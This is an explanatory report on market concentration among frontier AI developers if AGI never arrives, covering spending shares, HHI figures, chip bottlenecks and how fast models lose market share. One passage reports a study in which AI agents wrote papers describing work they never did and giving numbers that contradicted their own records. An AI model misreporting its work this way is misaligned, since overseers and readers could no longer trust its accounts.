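# Market concentration by AI developers in a world where AGI never arrives

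## What would a world with strong AI but no AGI look like?

Market concentration is the extent to which a few companies make most of the sales in a market. In artificial intelligence (AI), the concern centres on frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train models at or near the best available capability. They sell access to their models, as well as products that run on them, such as chatbots and coding tools. In 2023 and 2024, competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union began asking whether a few firms could come to control the market for models and, through it, much of the industries that depend on them.

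Several of these developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task people can do. If they never succeed, their models would still be very strong at many tasks, customers would keep paying for them, and the question of who controls the market would remain.

### What counts as AGI

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, defines AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task that humans can, so failing at even one kind of task disqualifies a system. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could beat people at 60% of paid work, fail at the rest, and count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under Korinek and Vipra's. The researcher François Chollet has proposed a third definition,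 under which AGI exists once nobody can devise a benchmark that is easy for people and impossible for AI.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people use the same term and believe they share a goal. They count eight senses of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to learn new ones, and its performance on data absent from its training. They argue that more careful wording would not end the dispute over what AGI means, because anyone who decides which abilities count is also deciding which abilities are worth having.

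The dispute became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Society also reports that Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So even people who agree on the test can disagree about whether to measure the model alone or with its surrounding tools.

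The definition of AGI used to have financial consequences as well. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine", 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes the contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts confirmed that AGI existed. In April 2026, the companies replaced that condition with a fixed end date of 2030.

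### How capable the models already are

A world without AGI could still have strong AI. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"; Wu, 2026) lists scores for the model Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. Astra scored lower on a test of complex professional tasks (59.3%) and on one that imitates untidy office workflows (41.4%).

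OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but fail at 75% of the harder coding for inference (running finished models).

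Scores like these are an imperfect guide to paid work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks favour tasks that someone can specify precisely and grade automatically, so they can overstate or understate what a model does in use. Still, if all development had stopped in December 2026, companies would have needed years to put the existing models to use.

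### Three ways of falling short

**Progress levels off.** In the simplest case, the best models stop improving, or nearly stop. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), set out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities and find the evidence too thin to rule out any of the four. They take a stall seriously because the "scaling laws", the observed regularity that models get predictably better with more parameters, data and computing power, are trends in past data and are not guaranteed to continue. Some experts also suspect that models rely mostly on memorisation and interpolation, which would limit how far they can improve, though others dispute this.

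In the OECD's stall scenario, companies keep building and spreading applications after the models stop improving. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, have written similar scenarios. In "Slow Burn", from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Plateau", from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, the models of 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. That detail is already out of date, and the OECD's evidence stops at October 2025, so a plateau that began now would start from a much higher level of capability than these scenarios describe.

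**Models improve only where someone can check the answer.** Software can test a computer program or verify a formal proof, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and check its score after each one. Developers can also train models on those scores. Choosing a research question or a business strategy produces no such score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

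Their best evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and further computing time. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both agent-written papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their credits unspent. The sample was small, the graders knew the papers were machine-written, and several of the researchers are publicly committed to a sceptical view of explosive AI progress, as they acknowledge.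 A repeat on one of the papers with another company's model and tools produced nearly all the same failures.

Two other tests had similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each on open scientific problems. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. These tests show that agents lagged behind human researchers in 2026, but they can't show that the gap will last, which the scenario without AGI assumes.

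If it did last, it would also slow AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a companion essay by members of the Kirgis team, uses Amdahl's law, which says that if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did half of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. But the result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has yet measured. If AI sped up nine-tenths of research by the same factor, the whole would go about nine times faster.

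**Models keep improving, and institutions adopt them slowly.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the same sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. The phrase is a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription that people treat AI as a tool they can and should control, without drastic policy measures. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, innovation (making products), adoption (deciding to use them) and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

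The "normal technology" view is compatible with rapid progress in AI models. When many readers moved towards it because they found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that these readers may have misunderstood it. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find candidate drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Many heads of AI companies expect instead that a strong enough system will overcome such obstacles. The slow-adoption view doesn't quite fit the premise that AGI never arrives, because a laboratory might one day build something close to AGI while hospitals, courts and banks changed at their usual pace. Market structure would be much the same in the two cases for a long time, since a developer earns money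 only from work that customers hand over.

### From chips to applications

The AI industry has four layers. In the first, chip companies design processors and specialist manufacturers make them. In the second, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out computing time. In the third, model developers buy that computing time and combine it with data and scarce specialist staff to train models. The fourth layer is applications, such as a coding assistant or an office suite with a built-in writing tool. The model market is the trade in access to models, and the application market is the trade in products and services built on them.

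Competition can differ sharply between layers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of sales of graphics processors for data centres, while many companies were competing in the model market. Some companies also work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its email and documents. Companies from other layers have also invested in model developers, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company did with Anthropic. Open-weight models, such as those in Meta's Llama series, are less tied to this arrangement because anyone may download their trained parameters and run them without paying the developer for each use.

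### Some terms from competition economics

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what competition would give, without losing most customers. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they often start from market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the percentage shares. Take four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

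The index is 1,000 for ten equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would rise to 3,400. Because the index squares each firm's market share, larger firms count disproportionately.

A high concentration index is a reason to look for market power but does not prove it. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, all of it for products that ran on OpenAI's models. Yet by September 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The models had become so similar that no developer could charge much more than its rivals.

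A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The market for AI models tends toward this because training is expensive and each further use is cheap. If training a model costs $1 billion, each use costs another $1, and customers want a billion uses, one developer can supply them for $2 each. Two developers who split the market must each pay for training, which raises the cost to $3 per use. If customers will pay a total of $10 billion beyond the running costs, the market can support ten developers when training costs $1 billion, but only two when it costs $5 billion. Korinek and Vipra describe how rising training costs reduce the number of firms a market can support, but also how better models attract more spending, which makes room for more firms. They could not say whether training costs or spending would grow faster.

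Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of supply, as when a developer sells both a model and a legal-research service built on it. This can benefit customers, who pay one company's profit margin instead of two. The danger is foreclosure, which means denying or degrading an input that rivals need. The developer could give competing legal-research firms an older or slower model, or give them the same model three months late.

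### Between a footnote and the whole economy

How much market concentration among AI developers matters depends on how much of the economy runs on models. Korinek and Vipra describe two extremes. The first is the view of pessimists in 2024, who thought AI would not get much beyond its abilities at the time. The economist Daron Acemoglu put its contribution to growth at 0.07% a year over the following decade. If that is right, concentration among AI developers will be "a footnote in economic history". At the other extreme, a developer achieves AGI. Its models could then do any cognitive work in any industry, the model market "would be the entire economy", and whoever controlled it would hold political as well as commercial power.

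The pessimists' premise about capability has already proved wrong, whether or not their growth estimate holds. That leaves a wide range of work between what they expected AI to do and what AGI could do. How much of it developers could reach depends on how AI falls short of AGI. If models level off, the market can grow only as far as present abilities allow, over the years companies need to adopt them. If models improve only on work that can be checked, software is the most exposed of the large industries, because so much of it comes with tests, while services that sell judgement are less exposed. Slow adoption gives the established firms in each industry time to respond, but it gives developers the same time to move in, so it protects no industry permanently.

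## How concentrated is the market for AI models now?

The market for AI models is highly concentrated when measured by what businesses pay, and it became more so in 2026. The text that models process on a popular service for software developers is spread across about a dozen suppliers, but this measure covers different customers and includes much work that earns the models' developers little or nothing.

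### Shares of spending

Companies that build AI into their own software usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and pay for each use. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a report from a venture-capital firm, Anthropic takes 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The HHI for the new shares is:

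55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% adds 25 points if one company holds it and almost nothing if many share it, so the index is about 4,070. The same calculation for the previous year gives between 2,770 and 2,914.

American antitrust agencies use the index when they review mergers. Their 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated; the threshold was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Any company with more than about 42% of sales puts its market above 1,800 by itself. Having such a share is not illegal in itself, since a company may win it by selling a better product, but the agencies look harder at mergers in such a market.

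Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its market shares are estimates, not metered sales. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) classes Menlo's 2025 market report as survey evidence, which depends on who answers and how well they know their company's bills. The exact shares therefore deserve some caution, but the broad result doesn't depend on them. If Menlo had credited Anthropic with ten points that belong to OpenAI, the shares would be 45%, 41% and 9%, and the index would still be 3,787. The companies' accounts also support Menlo's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, close to the ratio of 1.8 in Menlo's figures, even though OpenAI's total includes a large consumer business.

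### Shares of use

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers a single interface to hundreds of models. It publishes the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that each model processes. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149 from OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026. The largest supplier had 19% of the tokens, and every other supplier had less than 16%. The true HHI is somewhat higher because the calculation leaves out the squares of the smallest suppliers' shares, which OpenRouter reports only as a group.

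Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is between eight and nine on OpenRouter and about two and a half for enterprise spending.

Developers on OpenRouter have also spread their use more widely while enterprises have concentrated their spending. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, and a share of that size puts the index at 2,500 or more.

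### Why the two figures are so far apart

Price explains much of the gap. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's tokens, and American developers' models handled 33%. Suppose the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, roughly the discount that Demirer and colleagues find for open-weight models of equal ability. Customers would then spend $6.60 on Chinese models for every $33 they spent on American ones, and American developers would receive 83% of the money. Menlo finds a similar pattern among enterprises, where open-weight models account for 19% of use and 4% of spending. If both percentages describe the same market, open-weight models cost about four-fifths less per unit of use than closed ones.

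Much of that smaller sum never reaches the company that trained the model, because other companies can host an open-weight model and charge customers for access. A developer can therefore have a large share of use and almost no income from it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers hosted open-weight models, and each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models had at least ten hosts.

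OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most of them build apps, many work at young companies, and programming made up nearly half of their recent use in the 2025 data. They can try a new model with little extra work because every model on the service has the same interface. Agents now generate 80% of the tokens, according to Menlo, and an agent working through a long task can use far more tokens than a person asking questions.

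Anthropic's revenue depends on much larger buyers. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September 2026, according to the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

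Neither index measures whether customers would leave if prices rose. A cheap rival has a small share of spending even if other developers keep their prices down for fear of losing customers to it. It may also have a large share of tokens when the biggest spenders would never consider using it. Evidence about how customers choose models is needed to tell which is the case.

### How customers choose between models

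Demirer and colleagues collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages, with a continuous daily record from January 2025. They added records of firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. To compare models of similar ability, they used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from eight benchmarks. They warn that their market shares do not represent the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts start-ups and programmers, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third works at both Amazon and a university.

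They found that the leading developer changed quickly. Anthropic's share peaked in early 2025, and by the middle of the year Google led with just over 40% of tokens. In late August xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a coding model that took substantial share from both. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of use that month. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none existed in February.

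Even with fast turnover, new companies could struggle to join the leaders. Seventy-five developers had offered open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but the number offering closed models had stayed at ten since April. Some customers also stayed with one developer when they changed models. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly drew usage from older versions and had little effect on the usage of other companies' models.

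The researchers measured the price gap between open and closed models by regressing the logarithm of price on the ability index and other features of 152 models. The coefficient for open-weight models was about −2, so an open-weight model cost about *e*⁻² = 0.135 times as much as a comparable closed one. That is a discount of 87%, rounded to 90% in the paper's summary. Even so, open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and was back at 25% in December.

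Customers who pay seven times as much for a closed model that scores the same on benchmarks may be locked in to its seller, but they may also be getting something the benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues suggest that unmeasured differences in ability could explain the choice, as could buyers' concerns about privacy, reputation and support. On OpenRouter, at least, the preference for closed models did not last. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about two-thirds of use there. Improvements in open-weight models may have caused that shift as much as their low prices did.

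Price competition was much more active among open-weight models. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Developers of closed models generally kept each model at its launch price and often priced its successor similarly. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that, even among hosts of the same model, a 1% price cut raised a host's use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run.

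By 2026 price competition was reducing revenue at the top of the market too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic had 55% of enterprise API spending and still had to lower its prices, which is evidence against strong market power, though the cuts may also have followed falling costs.

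Customers can protect themselves by multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once. A firm that already has two suppliers can move work between them if one raises its price. Demirer and colleagues find that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Yet a single model accounted for over 90% of use at most of these firms, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation.

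That finding is limited because it counts models rather than suppliers. Its dates match those of the Azure records, in which OpenAI's models dominate. A firm that used two OpenAI models would count as multi-homing even though it had one supplier, and a firm that bought OpenAI's models on Azure and Anthropic's elsewhere would appear to use only OpenAI's. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that apps there commonly used several models at once. The evidence that switching is easy is therefore stronger for small developers than for large enterprises, which spend much more.

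The version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 uses only the OpenRouter data. It again reports frequent turnover among the leaders and a discount of about 90% on open-weight models.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic published its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026, when it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo reports that the company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion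 in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

Some headlines report a much larger loss. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion is an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value. Anthropic's operating loss over the nine months was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

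OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and loses far more. It took in $10.0 billion in the third quarter, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures come from investor documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, as relayed by 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue surges nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still widening"). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. The fair comparison is with Anthropic's adjusted result, which excludes both share-based pay and the donation charges. On these adjusted measures, Anthropic earned 15 cents for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.09.

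Neither result shows whether the companies have market power. Anthropic's adjusted profit means that its revenue now covers both its spending on new models and the cost of running them, which is more than observers thought the leading developers could manage in 2024. But a company with large fixed costs must charge more than its running costs to survive, even in a competitive market. OpenAI's losses could be due to rivals holding its prices down or to heavy spending on future growth.

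### Chips and cloud computing

Developers spend much of their revenue on computing power, and there are fewer companies supplying its parts than there are developers. The table puts these markets on one scale. The first row uses Menlo's shares and the others use Akimitsu's data, mostly for 2025. Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share, 86%, for AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing, so the index shown is 86², the lowest it could be.

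| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model APIs, by enterprise spending | Anthropic, 55% | about 4,070 |
| Models, by tokens on OpenRouter | largest supplier, 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | top three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest supplier, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | one company, about 86% | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
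| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into a working unit. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the wrong layer of the supply chain, because models are the least concentrated part and the real bottlenecks are in chips and minerals. The claim about chips and minerals is well supported, but the claim about models depends on measuring the market by tokens. Measured by enterprise spending, the model market is about as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory.

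Cloud computing falls below the 1,800 line, but its index leaves out the cloud companies' ties to model developers. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on partnerships and investments between model developers and the largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet) in FTC (2025). One issue was how such deals affect access to inputs such as computing power.

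Amazon and Google are each an investor in Anthropic, a supplier, a distributor and a competitor. Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company by 2025 and was its "primary training partner", meaning Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, out of $895.4 billion in commitments that run until 2045 and are nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Close to half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's marketplaces, and all three companies compete with it for users.

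Clouds that sell the same closed model compete little on price. Demirer and colleagues found almost no difference between sellers' prices for such models, which they attribute to contracts that require uniform prices.

The HHI treats every company as independent, so it also misses shareholdings between competitors. If Google and Anthropic were one company, the index for enterprise API spending would rise by 2 × 55 × 9 = 990 points, to about 5,060. Google owns only a minority stake in Anthropic, and the two still compete. But when Google loses a customer to Anthropic, it gets part of the profit back through its shares, so it has less reason to cut prices to keep that customer.

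## If progress levelled off, would the leading developers keep their advantage?

If the best models stopped improving, rival developers would probably match them within a year or two, judging by how quickly they have caught up so far. The leading developers might then lose their customers, though this is much less certain. High training costs could keep new competitors out, but many customers have dropped the leading model within months when a better one appeared.

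### Training costs and natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into pre-training, fine-tuning and answering requests. Pre-training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, is a large cost that the developer pays before selling anything. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less, and each request costs very little to answer. The same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread the cost of pre-training over customers in many industries.

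In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that costs like these may make some applications of machine learning natural monopolies. The argument is strongest for applications that are very expensive to develop and have strong network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

After a levelling-off, a second developer would raise the industry's costs by less, because each model could stay in service much longer. In the earlier example of a natural monopoly, each use cost $2 on average with one developer and $3 with two. Those averages would be the same if the example were ten times larger, with training costs of $10 billion and demand for 10 billion uses a year, but they assume that a developer must train a new model every year. If each model lasted five years, training would add 20 cents to the cost of each use with one developer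 and 40 cents with two, so the averages would be $1.20 and $1.40. The second developer would then raise the industry's costs by a sixth instead of by half.

New developers might still stay out. When two companies sell identical products, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price falls to the cost of one more use, which is $1 here. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither developer would then recover the $10 billion it spent on training. A company that foresaw this wouldn't train a model, but one that had already trained a model would keep selling it as long as the price covered the running costs. How concentrated the market remained would therefore depend heavily on how many strong developers there were when progress stopped.

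Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training is cheap compared with demand. In their example, $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion. Four developers could each train a model and the industry would still cover its costs, if competition didn't lower prices. But the $1 billion covers only a single training run, and leading developers spend far more on the research behind it. A levelling-off would strengthen the argument, because much of that research would be pointless if it no longer produced better models.

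### Why the market has not tipped

A market tips when growth makes a company more attractive to customers, or cheaper to run, until it is far ahead of its rivals. Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened to many digital platforms after 2000. A first mover attracted imitators, and they competed fiercely for years, often at a loss. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, most of the companies failed or sold up, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. The causes included economies of scale, network effects, customer inertia and data feedback loops, in which a company with more users collects more data and uses it to improve its product.

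Some of these forces are weaker for AI models. One person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more useful to others, and user data is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also point out that a developer with a better model can use it to speed up its own research and build the next model sooner, an advantage that platforms lacked. That advantage would shrink if research stopped producing better models.

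OpenAI's early lead narrowed as competitors improved. It had a clear technical lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, which asks users to choose between two models' answers. The top model would beat the second only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after it was founded. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026.

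A developer could still come to dominate the market, even though competition is fierce now. Korinek and Vipra argue that companies in older platform markets accepted years of losses because each hoped to be the one that survived. Investors in AI developers may be making the same bet. If progress levelled off, investors would have less reason to pay for building better models, but they could still pay for competition over customers.

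### How quickly models lose market share

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured how long a successful model keeps its place in the market. They used OpenRouter marketplace records covering 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is a fixed set of trained parameters, so its capability doesn't change after release. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list prices, and combined its benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, in units of one standard deviation across the models on sale.

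A version counts as "frontier" here if its capability was in the top tenth of those available when it appeared. Counting from its fifth week on sale, the median frontier version lost half its revenue share in 12 weeks and about 96% in a year. Newer versions from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price changes explained almost none of the loss.

A smaller share did not always mean less revenue, because the marketplace's total revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median earned only 8% less than it had at the start.

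To explain the decline, Zhang and colleagues use a logit model, a standard way to estimate how buyers choose between products. Leaving out speed and other features, version *i*'s market share is:

*s*ᵢ = exp(θ*k*ᵢ − λ ln *p*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θ*k*ⱼ − λ ln *p*ⱼ)

Here *k* is capability, *p* is price, θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, and λ measures how strongly they respond to price. The denominator sums over every option a buyer has. The researchers estimate θ at 2.74, so a version one standard deviation more capable than an equally priced rival gets about 15 times the rival's share (e^2.74 ≈ 15).

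If a version stays the same while its rivals improve at rate *g*, the top of the fraction stays still and the bottom grows. The version's share then decays at the rate:

θ × (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *g*

Frontier versions held 1.6% of the market on average in their first year, and the frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 a year, which would leave a version with 6% of its original share after 12 months (e^−2.78 ≈ 0.06). Adding up the share that other products actually took, without using θ or *g*, gives 2.56.

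Revenue share decayed at an average rate of 0.070 a week, which gives a half-life of about 10 weeks (ln 2 / 0.070). Because decay is proportional to rivals' progress, if rivals progressed a fifth as fast, the rate would fall to 0.014 and the half-life would rise to about 50 weeks. If rivals stopped improving, revenue share would not decay under this formula.

A levelling-off would prolong the life of existing models, but only once both leaders and followers had stopped improving. Until then, a leader could no longer defend its position in the usual way, by releasing a better model. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though none of its versions stayed on top for long. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a typical leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on would lose share at a rate of 2.07 a year, leaving it with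 about 13% of its former share after 12 months.

When a new release put a developer well ahead of the other leading developers, the developer's lead shrank on average from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on 47 such releases, but it suggests that leads in capability last for a year or two, much longer than the success of any one version.

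### Uses in which models last longer

The speed of decay varies widely with what customers use the model for. These are Zhang and colleagues' estimates for frontier versions in seven of the twelve uses they studied:

| Use | Decay per week | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.081 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 0.049 | 14 weeks |
| Finance | 0.037 | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 0.031 | 22 weeks |
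| Role-play | 0.024 | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.018 | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.000 | none |

Programming is the use most sensitive to capability, with a θ of 3.0, compared with 0.5 for trivia questions and between 1.5 and 2.3 for the other uses. This makes sense if a slightly better model fixes a program that the previous model could not, while an older model already answers most trivia questions well enough. The formula predicts the measured rates well on average across all twelve uses.

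Translation is the main exception. The formula predicts a decay of 0.032 a week there, but the researchers measured none. They note that customers keep adopting a new translation model for most of its first year, so the measurement combines that long rise with the later decline. Translation models did lose share after each version peaked, at about a third of the predicted rate. The models people used for translation in 2026 were 25 weeks old on average, compared with nine weeks for programming.

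OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and its data exclude developers' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model thoroughly to switch more slowly.

The 50-week half-life also assumes that buyers would keep choosing as they do now. Their estimated sensitivity to capability, θ, has already fallen, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, perhaps because the most popular models had become more alike. After a long levelling-off, buyers might care less about small differences in capability and more about price. The study has no good experiment for measuring their response to price, λ, and its estimates range from 0.69 to about 2. If an equally capable rival charged half as much as the leader, it would get 1.6 times the leader's share at the low end and four times at the high end.

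### Imitation and open-weight models

Developers have repeatedly matched earlier models at a small fraction of the original cost. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, with V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. V3 was far better, and its training run cost just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that DeepSeek's published work lets others repeat the result without paying for the research again.

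Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, the $10 billion model in the earlier example would cost $1.25 billion to reproduce after two years. An entrant that sold 5 billion uses a year for five years could recover that by adding only 5 cents to the price of each use. However, the estimate comes from a period of intense and fairly open research. Korinek and Vipra note that the leading developers have published much less about their methods since 2022, which makes imitation harder.

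Developers of open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the leaders even while the leaders were advancing. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the best model of any kind and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 standard deviations to 0.39, according to Zhang and colleagues. If the leaders stopped improving and the followers advanced at the frontier's recent pace, the remaining gap would close in less than five months.

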